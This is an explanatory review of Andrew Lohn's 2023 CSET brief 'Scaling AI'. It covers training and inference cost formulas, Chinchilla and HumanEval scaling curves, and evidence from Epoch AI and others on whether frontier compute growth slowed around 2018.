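# Andrew Lohn's report "Scaling AI" on the cost and performance of the largest AI models

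## What is the report, and what question did it set out to answer?

*Scaling AI*, by Andrew Lohn, is an issue brief about the cost and performance of the largest language models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, published it in December 2023, nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text, and for several years developers had improved these models largely by making them bigger. Lohn asked how much more the models would improve with more money, and whether developers were still increasing their spending as quickly as before.

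Lohn wrote that more scaling "will certainly lead to increased performance", but with "sharply diminishing" returns. For example, a tenfold larger budget raised the share of a model's attempts at programming problems that succeeded from about 65% to about 75%. Lohn also thought the shrinking gains were already affecting what developers did. Lohn wrote in the summary that growth in the computing behind the largest models "appears to be slowing", and in the closing pages that the expense "has likely already changed the trajectory of the trend". Users also mostly downloaded small models, even when larger ones were free. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, a one-page digest for decision-makers, still describes scaling as "a viable path to further progress".

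Lohn was a senior fellow at CSET. By the time the brief came out, Lohn was also on loan to the White House's National Security Council staff as director for emerging technology, but had finished the work before starting there. While preparing the brief, Lohn did paid work red-teaming Meta's and OpenAI's language models, which means attacking them on the companies' behalf to find weaknesses. Tamay Besiroglu and Lennart Heim reviewed the draft. They knew Lohn's data at first hand and were not outsiders to it, because both had co-written *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, which introduced the dataset Lohn used to look for a slowdown.

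### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Training happens before release, while inference, which means running the finished model, happens every time somebody uses it. One answer takes far less arithmetic than training did, but the total grows with each answer. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has said that inference accounts for 80 to 90% of the computing in AI applications, according to Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), the forerunner of the 2023 brief.

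The basic unit of this arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, such as one addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Older papers often count in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take a standard laptop about a year. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

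Public discussion of a model's size usually focused on its number of parameters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained about this in April 2023 and, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, compared it to the gigahertz race among chipmakers in the 1990s and early 2000s. Lohn preferred to measure size by training compute because a small model can outperform a larger one if it trains for longer on more text, as Google had shown with Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters. By Lohn's figures, a model with a trillion parameters would have cost about $25 million to train under the recipe that developers followed before Chinchilla, and about $650 million under Chinchilla's. The second model would be much more capable with the same number of parameters. The parameter count also overstates the capability of "mixture of experts" models,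 some of which have over a trillion parameters, because they join several smaller specialized models and send each query to the most suitable one.

### The trend and its price

Worry about how long compute could keep growing goes back to OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. It first appeared as *AI and Compute*, a title Lohn and Musser later reused. OpenAI's researchers estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems. When they knew enough about a system's design, they counted its operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization, usually a third. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that popularized deep learning, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, was about 300,000 times higher. Compute had been doubling every 3.4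 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year, compared with doubling about every two years before 2012.

OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It expected cost to limit the growth eventually, but in 2018 that limit seemed some way off, because the largest runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars and the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

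Less than two months later, Carey (2018) estimated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long the trend could last. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that the US government could spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on a single experiment, roughly the share that went to the Manhattan Project at its peak. With costs rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, an experiment would cost that much in five to six years. Technology companies would have to drop out earlier, and a leap in specialized chips might extend the trend by three or four years. Overall, Carey estimated that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years.

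Lohn and Musser returned to the argument in January 2022 with a cloud provider's price list. They took what Google charged for renting its own AI chips, assumed that the chips ran constantly at their advertised maximum, and arrived at about $450 per petaflop/s-day. At that rate GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million. They knew this was low, since developers seldom get more than 30 to 50% of a chip's advertised speed, and thought $4.6 million nearer the truth; they wanted to avoid exaggerating the problem. Then they extended OpenAI's line. At the end of 2021 it called for a model of just over a million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of over $450 million, and the bill doubled every 3.4 months after that. Lohn and Musser set the results beside some famously expensive projects:

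| Date on the trend | Cost of the largest training run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US laser-fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | Search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion | A year of the Apollo program, at the same share of GDP |
| June 2026 | More than US GDP | The whole US economy |

"Scaling AI" treated even the price of the Higgs search as improbable for a single model in the near term. On cost alone, it expected the trend to break "within two to three years at the latest", if it had not already. Falling compute prices would only slightly delay the date when the projected cost passed US GDP. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every four years, that date would move back five months, to November 2026. If the doubling took only two years, it would move back eleven months, to May 2027.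 The delays are short because compute on the trend grew 11.5-fold a year, and even the faster fall in prices only reduces the growth in cost to about eightfold a year.

Lohn and Musser also described two obstacles that money alone would not remove. One was the supply of chips. They used shipments of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training), Nvidia's market share and the fraction of its revenue that came from data centers to estimate that about 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 a single model would need every such chip in every data center for three years. The estimate is rough and probably too high, but even a tenfold error would shift the date by only a year.

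The other obstacle was getting many processors to work together. The largest models no longer fit on one chip. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, occupied 280 GPUs. Its developers spread the layers over 35 servers and split each layer across eight GPUs. The chips have to pass intermediate results to one another, and at large enough scales this communication becomes congested. Lohn and Musser thought this was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

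### How the forecast fared

The trend did break. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $100 million to train, but it would have cost more than $8 billion if costs had followed the line that Lohn and Musser extended.

The $100 million figure is a round number from Altman, who said "more than" that, as quoted by Meyer (2024) in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. Estimates vary widely depending on which costs they include. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) put GPT-4 at $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the final training run. Their estimates from cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, and they estimate that the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. All these figures are far below the trend. Cottier and colleagues found that costs have grown 2.4-fold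 a year since 2016 across the models with the most training compute at their release.

In a separate calculation, made before GPT-4 existed, Lohn and Musser estimated that it would cost about $200 million. They assumed a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, a hundred times the size of GPT-3. Their cost estimate was of the right order of magnitude, but the assumed size was much too large if the reports of 1 to 1.8 trillion parameters that Meyer cites are correct.

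Training compute had probably stopped doubling every 3.4 months well before GPT-4, and even before Lohn and Musser wrote. By their own figures, a model on that trend would have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day OpenAI released GPT-3, more than five times what GPT-3 had used. They noted the shortfall, but elsewhere in the same brief they wrote that the doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, which is hard to reconcile with it. A month after the brief appeared, Sevilla and colleagues published estimates from 123 systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. They found a doubling time of about six months since 2010, and of about ten months for the largest models since late 2015. They thought the earlier analysis had used too few systems and fitted one trend where there were two.

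*Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, directly criticizes the 2022 brief's projection of when training would become unaffordable. Its author judged that a $450 million training run "almost certainly" had not produced any known, published system in 2021, and was 70% confident that the year's most expensive run cost less than $45 million. Lohn and Musser also assumed that costs would grow at about double the historical rate that Epoch AI estimated. At Epoch AI's rate, the rise in cost that they projected by 2027 would take until 2032, or until 2043 at the slower rate it found for the largest systems.

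The criticism weakens the dates more than the argument. Lohn and Musser extended the trend to an absurd result to show that it could not continue, and that reasoning works for any cost that grows much faster than the economy. Epoch AI's author accepted that growth in spending looked unsustainable over the next few decades. When Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation in 2022 with a six-month doubling time, it found that the trend could last another 8 to 18 years, depending on how quickly hardware improved. Meyer reports that Heim, one of the reviewers of the 2023 brief, warned in 2023 that the hardware for one frontier model could in theory cost more than the entire US GDP around the mid-2030s. This is the 2022 argument with a date about a decade later. For comparison, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent a total of nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third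 quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* data.

### From a necessary slowdown to an observed one

By late 2023, governments had practical reasons to ask how far scaling would go. Lohn lists the policy questions under discussion at the time: whether companies should agree to a six-month moratorium on further growth, and whether governments should do more to block sales of specialized chips to rival nations, pay for the most powerful models themselves, or provide computing hardware to their own citizens. Lohn observed that many of these questions depend on the idea that AI will make substantial progress simply because developers give it more compute. If the returns are small, a moratorium prevents less and a national computing center achieves less. Lohn did not go that far, because a small improvement might "unlock" a valuable or dangerous ability, and recommended research into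 where such thresholds lie.

The claim had also changed since 2022. Lohn and Musser had argued that the trend must end because nobody could pay for it to continue, and they gave a date by which it would. In 2023 Lohn named no spending ceiling and no date. Lohn wrote that developers could still train models substantially larger than the existing ones, though probably not large enough to resume the trend of the 2010s, and that they seemed reluctant to spend more, probably because of diminishing returns. Lohn now relied on the record of actual training runs, in which growth seemed to be slowing, instead of projected prices. The possibility that a slowdown "may have already begun", a secondary point in 2022, had become a main finding.

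The advice to policymakers also became more modest. Lohn and Musser had told them to put talent ahead of computing power and to help researchers outside the big laboratories get access to large models. In "Scaling AI", Lohn mainly asked them to give the value and risk of further investment "extra scrutiny", and suggested that funding fundamental research might lead to more efficient solutions than funding larger machines. This advice depended on a reading of recent data, which later training runs could contradict, unlike the arithmetic of 2022.

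## How does the report turn compute into dollars, and dollars into performance?

Lohn priced training by the hour. "Scaling AI" assumes that developers rent A100s, Nvidia's main training chip of the early 2020s, and that each chip performs 163 trillion FLOP per second, about half its advertised maximum. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, the formula is:

cost = training compute ÷ (163 trillion × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

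Amazon charged $32.77 an hour for eight A100s at list price, or $11.57 with a three-year commitment, which is $4.10 or $1.45 per GPU-hour. At those prices, the $100 million that Lohn took as GPT-4's cost buys between 24.4 million and 69.1 million GPU-hours, or 1.43 × 10²⁵ to 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI later used GPT-4's hardware and training time to estimate its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which falls inside that range.

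Lohn's $650 million price for a trillion-parameter model does not follow from the formula. Such a model needs 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 216 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $886 million at list price, the basis Lohn gives. The $650 million figure matches a price of $3 per GPU-hour, which appears nowhere in the brief. With the three-year discount, the model would cost about $313 million, so the choice of contract changes the estimate more than the error does.

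### The Chinchilla trend

The 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla. They asked how a developer with a fixed compute budget should divide it between a larger model and more training text. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. They trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. One of their three methods fitted this equation:

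loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. All three methods showed that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, each roughly with the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on 3.2 times as much text. Under the earlier recipe, the model would be 5.5 times as large and trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

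To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The usual rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters then takes about 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP, which is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a trillion parameters.

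A trillion parameters is far more than any model in the experiments had, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. The rule also minimizes only the training loss for a given training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A developer who expects many users can save money overall by training a smaller model for longer, and Lohn assumed that companies did this.

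Lohn used the trend to estimate GPT-4's size from its cost. The body of the brief gives a range of 369 to 520 billion parameters, while Appendix A gives 327 to 550 billion. The ranges probably differ because they use different prices. Appendix A uses Amazon's prices, which differ by a factor of 2.8, and the top of its range is about the square root of 2.8 times the bottom. The narrower range fits prices that differ by a factor of two, and the endnote beside it cites a 50% discount from Microsoft, whose cloud OpenAI used. Both ranges assume a single dense model, although Lohn thought GPT-4 probably combined several smaller ones.

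### What a larger budget buys

For performance, Lohn relied on a graph in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It uses HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write short Python programs. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six levels of difficulty. The graph covers the 23 problems in the third-easiest level. Models of different sizes wrote many solutions to each problem, and OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates. The result followed an approximate power law, where p is the pass rate, C is training compute, and a and k are positive constants:

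−mean(ln p) = a × C^(−k)

OpenAI fitted the curve to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's result. The predictions for the other difficulty levels were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

Lohn converted compute into dollars by setting GPT-4's compute equal to $100 million, and converted the logarithms back into pass rates. He did not publish the equation of the extended curve, but readers can check the curve using the rounded figures. The last column below continues a plain power law through the first two points.

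| Training budget | Pass rate according to Lohn | Plain power law |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% | 74% |
| $1 billion | About 80% | 82% |
| $1 trillion | Just over 91% | 94% |
| $1 quadrillion | Below 94.4% | 98% |

On the plain power law, −ln p falls by about a third with each tenfold increase in spending, from 0.446 at $10 million to 0.301 at $100 million and 0.062 at $1 trillion. Rounding cannot explain the gap between the power law and Lohn's figure at $1 trillion, because any pair of pass rates that round to 64% at $10 million and 74% at $100 million gives roughly 93 to 95% at $1 trillion. Lohn's figures instead imply a curve with a floor, which adds a constant to the right-hand side of the equation. −ln p never falls below that constant, so the pass rate never reaches 100%. If such a curve is fitted to Lohn's figures for $10 million, $100 million and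 $1 trillion, the pass rate levels off at roughly 95%.

Lohn may have carried the floor over from other scaling laws. In Appendix C of "Scaling AI", he fits the scores of Meta's LLaMA models with power laws that have three parameters, presumably an amplitude, an exponent and a floor. OpenAI included a floor in its equation for loss but not in its equation for HumanEval.

The choice greatly affects Lohn's most striking number, an endnote's estimate that matching the then-record HumanEval score of 94.4% by scale alone would cost over a quadrillion dollars. The cost is so high because 94.4% lies just below the level where the curve flattens out. On the plain power law, the same score would cost about $1.6 trillion, with a wide margin for rounding. The right choice depends on whether a large enough model would eventually solve every problem. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution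 Evaluation* (2023) assumes that it would and derives an equation with no floor. The data end at GPT-4, and a trillion dollars is 10,000 times GPT-4's budget, so they cannot settle the question.

The conversion to pass rates has a smaller flaw. Averaging logarithms and then undoing the logarithm gives a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average whenever the problems differ in difficulty. If a model solves one problem every time and another a quarter of the time, its average pass rate is 62.5%, but the geometric mean is 50%. Lohn describes the result as the chance that a program works, so the curve somewhat understates performance on these 23 problems. Lohn also noticed that GPT-4's 74% exceeds the 67% reported for it on HumanEval, and suggested that the lower figure covers all the problems. That is probably right, and using the geometric mean would only have narrowed the gap.

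Diminishing returns also come partly from how performance is measured. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so gains on any one test must eventually shrink, even if the model is still improving quickly on harder ones. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei describes a similar curve with a hypothetical example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a stake in the answer. He thinks each tenfold increase is well worth paying for because it may be the difference between the skill of an undergraduate and that of someone with a PhD.

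### Ingenuity against scale

Lohn pointed out that the 94.4% record came from a system that used GPT-4 more cleverly, not from a larger model. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method of this sort. The program has the model propose several steps, collects feedback on them, scores the results, and continues from the most promising ones. If an attempt fails, the model writes a note on what went wrong for the next try. With GPT-4, this method reached 92.7% on HumanEval, compared with the 67.0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 answering directly. The method needs no further training, but it costs more to use because the model has to run many times for each problem.

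Later models showed the same thing without any search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, cost "a few $10M's" to train, according to Amodei. On Lohn's curve, a model in that price range has a pass rate of about 70%. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports 92.0%, which the curve does not reach even at a trillion dollars. Anthropic's score covers all of HumanEval, while Lohn's curve covers 23 problems of moderate difficulty. But GPT-4 did worse on the whole set than on those 23, so the difference probably puts Claude at a disadvantage. A more serious caveat is that HumanEval had been public since 2021, so later models may have been trained on some of its problems.

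This is consistent with OpenAI's power law, which compares models built by the same method, but it shows that the law poorly predicts what a given sum will buy a few years later. Amodei estimated in early 2025 that better methods were cutting the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold a year. Lohn based his case for funding research rather than larger machines on such gains, but Amodei sees less of a choice between the two because developers who find a more efficient method usually spend the savings on training a better model.

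### Emergent abilities

Averages over many problems can also hide sudden changes. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models barely have it and it appears abruptly as models grow. Lohn thought many such jumps were artifacts of measurement, citing a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, and gave multiplication as an example. A model writes the answer digit by digit, and one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, so the test score can jump even when accuracy per digit improves smoothly. If the answer has ten digits and the errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right 80% of the time will give a correct answer only 11% of the time. At 90% per digit this rises to 35%, and at 99% to 90%.

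Later work found jumps that this explanation does not cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scoring on MMLU with the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models differing only in their random starting points fell into separate clusters on addition problems, even with a continuous measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks, such as French-to-English translation, on which jumps remain whichever metric researchers choose.

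The scoring method still explains some of the difficulty. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options. Lohn's claim covered only "many" emergent abilities. Lohn proposed predicting when models might become capable of complex tasks, such as writing original malware, by breaking the tasks into simpler parts that follow power laws. That should work for tasks like multiplication, but it is less promising where the parts themselves improve in jumps.

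### The cost of running a model

Lohn's formula for running costs starts from the computer's memory. To produce a token, the chips have to load all of the model's parameters, and Lohn assumed that this step takes the most time. If N is the number of parameters, each stored in two bytes, then:

cost per token = 2N ÷ memory bandwidth × price per GPU-hour ÷ 3,600

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that a chip can load per second. The number of chips drops out, because ten chips finish in a tenth of the time but cost ten times as much per hour. The cost of running a model is therefore proportional to its size. On the Chinchilla trend, size grows with the square root of training compute, so a model that costs 100 times as much to train costs ten times as much to run. In dollars, Lohn's result is:

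cost per thousand tokens ≈ 2.35 × 10⁻⁵ × √(training cost)

For GPT-4, the formula turns the $100 million budget into about 590 billion parameters, which take up 1.18 terabytes. An A100 loads 2 terabytes per second, so one pass takes 0.59 seconds and costs $0.00024 at the three-year price, or $0.24 per thousand tokens. Appendix B misprints the bandwidth as 2 gigabytes per second. The coefficient in the formula shows that Lohn used the correct value, since the misprinted one would give a cost of about $235 per thousand tokens.

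A more important problem is that the formula assigns the whole cost of loading the parameters to a single token. A company serving many users at the same time can load the parameters once to produce the next token of every user's reply. Lohn listed the number of simultaneous requests, or batch size, among the factors that affect cost, but left it out of the formula.

The omission also undermines a comparison that Lohn offered in support. In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), Pope, Douglas and colleagues at Google report that 64 of the company's chips, running the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, generated a 64-token reply in 1.9 seconds. Lohn priced this at $0.76 per thousand tokens and called it consistent with the $0.24 estimate, although it is three times as high. But the chips were generating 64 replies at once, so the cost was a little over one cent per thousand tokens,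 not counting the cost of processing each user's message. With 512 replies at once, it falls to about half a cent, although each reply takes six seconds.

OpenAI charged $0.12 per thousand tokens, and Lohn inferred that it might be recovering only half its costs. That inference does not hold for a busy service, because the estimate behind it leaves out batching. Lohn's lower cost estimate of $0.04, which assumes a smaller model and fewer bits per parameter, also leaves out batching.

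The square-root rule still holds after the correction. Pope and colleagues found that cost was also proportional to the number of parameters at large batch sizes, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the same relation for short inputs. But the rule depends on developers following the Chinchilla trend. If they train smaller models for longer, running costs rise more slowly than the square root.

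The rule also holds technology fixed, but prices have fallen quickly. According to Amodei, Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored GPT-4 on almost every benchmark 15 months after the latter's release, at about a tenth of the price. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. In May 2026 it also found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, though that capacity was expanding rapidly too. Its November figures show the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, growing 4.6-fold in a year.

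## Why did the report conclude that growth was slowing, and does the evidence hold?

Lohn thought that these costs and shrinking gains had already slowed growth in the largest models, and that users preferred smaller ones. He therefore argued that further scaling needed more justification than it had received. There is strong evidence that growth slowed around 2018, though growth remained fast afterwards. The evidence that cost caused the slowdown is much weaker.

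### The kinked trend

Lohn used Epoch AI's database of notable AI models and kept those trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. On a logarithmic chart, growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line. Lohn compared the best-fitting straight line with the best-fitting line that bends once.

A kinked line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has two extra numbers to adjust: the date of the bend and the growth rate after it. To allow for this, Lohn used two standard scores, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

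AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

L measures how probable the data are if the line is right, k is the number of adjustable numbers and n is the number of models in the sample. Lower scores are better. A closer fit lowers both scores and each extra adjustable number raises them, but the BIC penalty is heavier for any sample of eight or more models.

The kinked line did much better than the straight line on both AIC and BIC. Lohn wrote that, according to AIC, there was a one in fifty million chance that the straight line was better. The kinked line's BIC was better by 32 points, and a difference of 5 to 10 already counts as strong evidence. Together, the two results imply a sample of about 40 models.

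These odds only compare the two lines and don't give the probability that either one describes AI development correctly. They also assume that each model is independent evidence. In a sample of 40, a few unusual models can have a large effect on the result.

### The AlphaGo outliers

Two of DeepMind's Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used far more compute than other systems of their time. Most of that compute went into simulating games to generate training data, so the two programs are poor evidence of what language model developers were doing.

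AlphaGo Zero came out in October 2017. GPT-3 followed two and a half years later with only about 1.5 times as much compute, according to a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite. Growth up to GPT-4 is therefore about 2.4-fold a year when measured from AlphaGo Zero, but about 4.5-fold a year when measured from GPT-3. The outliers make growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterward.

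Lohn's selection rule also made the later part of the trend look flatter. While AlphaGo Zero held the compute record, a model needed at least a tenth of its compute to enter the sample. This excluded smaller models from the next few years, so the later part of the trend started from a high level.

Sevilla and colleagues had warned in 2022 against fitting trends to record-setting models for this reason. In their data, leaving out the two AlphaGo programs almost removed the slowdown among record setters. Without them, compute doubled every 7.5 months from 2016 onwards, compared with every 7.2 months before.

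### Epoch AI's re-analysis

In May 2024, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with 333 compute estimates, compared with 98 for the same era in the 2022 study. It cited Lohn's result but used a simpler selection rule, which counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Under this rule, an outlier takes one of the ten places but doesn't exclude all the models far below it.

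The evidence for a slowdown held up. In the table below, the last column shows how much better the kinked line scored than the straight one on BIC, and the brackets contain 90% confidence intervals.

| Models included | Growth per year, straight line | Growth per year after the bend | Date of the bend | BIC lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models since 2010 | 5.3-fold | 3.3-fold (2.8 to 4.1) | January 2018 | 38 |
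| The same, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 5.3-fold | 4.2-fold (3.6 to 4.9) | January 2018 | 21 |
| Ten largest language models since June 2017 | 10-fold | 5.0-fold (3.1 to 7.3) | June 2020 | 15 |

Leaving out the two AlphaGo programs nearly halves the BIC lead, to 21, which is still strong evidence of a bend. The bend's date is less certain, and without those programs it could fall anywhere between October 2016 and August 2019. Epoch AI also tried a line that could both jump to a new level and change slope. It fitted about as well and put recent growth at 4.4-fold a year with the AlphaGo programs and 4.8-fold without them. Epoch AI settled on about fourfold a year for the recent frontier, but warned that the figure depends on choices like these.

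Lohn was therefore right that growth had slowed, but his test did not support the claim that it "appears to be slowing" still. A kinked line has a constant growth rate on each side of the bend, so it can show that growth slowed at some point but not that the slowing continues. At 4.2-fold a year, compute doubles in less than six months.

Epoch AI checked the later rate by projecting growth of fourfold a year from GPT-3. The projected training compute was 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with about twice that, and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra appeared with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. Growth at the frontier had therefore not slowed further by the time Lohn published "Scaling AI" that same month.

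Lohn also acknowledged that compute might be growing more smoothly across all models than among the largest, and noted that testing this would require a representative dataset. Epoch AI's database is not fully representative, but compute across all its notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with no clear change in the growth rate.

### The gaps between GPT models

Lohn's other evidence for a slowdown was OpenAI's release schedule. GPT-2 came about 250 days after the first GPT, GPT-3 about 500 days after GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 1,000 days after GPT-3. OpenAI said in June 2023 that it was not training GPT-5, which Lohn found believable partly because the gaps between releases had been growing.

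The gaps alone don't show how fast compute grew, because growth also depends on how much larger each model was. Compute grows at the same rate whether it increases tenfold in 250 days, a hundredfold in 500 days or 10,000-fold in 1,000 days. GPT-4 used about 68 times as much compute as GPT-3, so that step matches the trend for the whole frontier.

The GPT series slowed down when the size of the steps is included. Epoch AI found average growth of 10.9-fold a year across five GPT models, and a slowing trend fitted them better. But five models are very few, and the confidence interval runs from 4-fold to 63-fold. The early GPTs were also small compared with the largest AI systems of their day, so OpenAI could scale them up quickly for a while. Across all of OpenAI's top models, growth was 5.3-fold a year.

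### Did cost cause the slowdown?

The timing counts against Lohn's explanation. The bend in the growth trend came around 2018, and Lohn estimates that GPT-3 cost only about $3 million two years later. OpenAI then paid far more for GPT-4, so GPT-3 can't have been near the limit of what developers would spend.

Diminishing returns don't explain the timing of the slowdown either, because OpenAI's power law has no point at which returns suddenly get worse. They could have slowed growth only in combination with something that changed around 2018, such as the cost of training.

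The AlphaGo programs offer some evidence of a limit on spending. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. The most prominent projects were getting cheaper, as one would expect if companies had become reluctant to spend. But the AlphaGo and StarCraft programs brought their developer a lot of publicity, which may have justified unusual budgets. Epoch AI also found a slowdown even without the AlphaGo programs.

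Epoch AI tentatively offers a different explanation, which it calls a "compute overhang". In the early 2010s, researchers trained models on far less hardware than was available. Once they saw that larger models worked better, they could quickly scale up by using more existing chips. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain, and growth slowed. At GPT-3's estimated cost per FLOP, a run of that size would have cost about $150,000, so the price of the run itself probably didn't cause the slowdown.

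The two explanations overlap because somebody has to pay for the cluster. Buying the hardware can cost far more than using it for a single training run, as it did for GPT-4, so cost could have slowed developers even when individual runs were cheap.

The two explanations predict different patterns of later growth. If developers were holding back because each improvement cost more than the last, growth should have kept slowing as runs became more expensive. If they had used up an initial surplus of hardware, growth should have settled at a lower but steady rate. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the cost of the largest runs rose more than twentyfold, yet growth stayed at four- to fivefold a year. This favors Epoch AI's explanation, that the surplus ran out. The later slowdown in language models also favors it, since their growth rate roughly halved around 2020, when they caught up with the largest AI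 systems of other kinds. But Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and a few years of steady growth can't rule out that cost will limit growth once runs become even more expensive.

Sevilla and colleagues list other possible causes of the slower growth they saw among large models between 2016 and 2022. One is the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, which pushed GPU prices in Germany and Austria to as much as three times the list price. The shortage may have held back later models, but it came too late to cause a slowdown that began in 2018. The difficulty of splitting a model across many chips fits that date better. Companies may also have trained large models without disclosing them, in which case growth slowed less than the data suggest.

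### What users download

Lohn thought demand for larger models might be weaker than people had assumed. His evidence came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that anyone can download. In July 2023 its two most popular language models were versions of BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, with 110 million and 561 million parameters. Each was downloaded more than 40 million times a month. Models with more than a billion parameters were hundreds or thousands of times less popular than those just below that size.

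Much of this difference comes from what the models are used for. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa are encoders, which turn text into numbers that other software can use to search or classify it. Unlike GPT-4, they don't write answers to questions. A developer who downloads BERT to sort customer complaints isn't choosing it over a larger chatbot, because the task doesn't require one.

Lohn recognized that some applications gain little from scale. In translation, for example, many languages have too little written text to make larger models worthwhile. He also cited a survey in which the vast majority of AI researchers did not work on the general-purpose models that need extreme amounts of compute. This explains why small models are popular, so their popularity is weak evidence of how much demand there is for the largest ones.

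The download figures for Meta's LLaMA are more informative, because its versions do the same kind of work. Users downloaded the version with 7 billion parameters 25 times as often as the one with 65 billion. Lohn suggested that the smaller version was good enough for many purposes and could run on a single GPU, while the larger one typically needed several.

Even so, downloads don't measure use directly. A company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it, while an automated program may download the same small model every time it runs. Hugging Face counts web requests for a model's files, which Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls a very noisy measure, though the best available. The figures also omit the most capable models, which are proprietary, and Lohn warned that this could bias the data against users who need the best performance.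 Only about 10% of the models on the site listed their number of parameters, although these accounted for just over half of all downloads.

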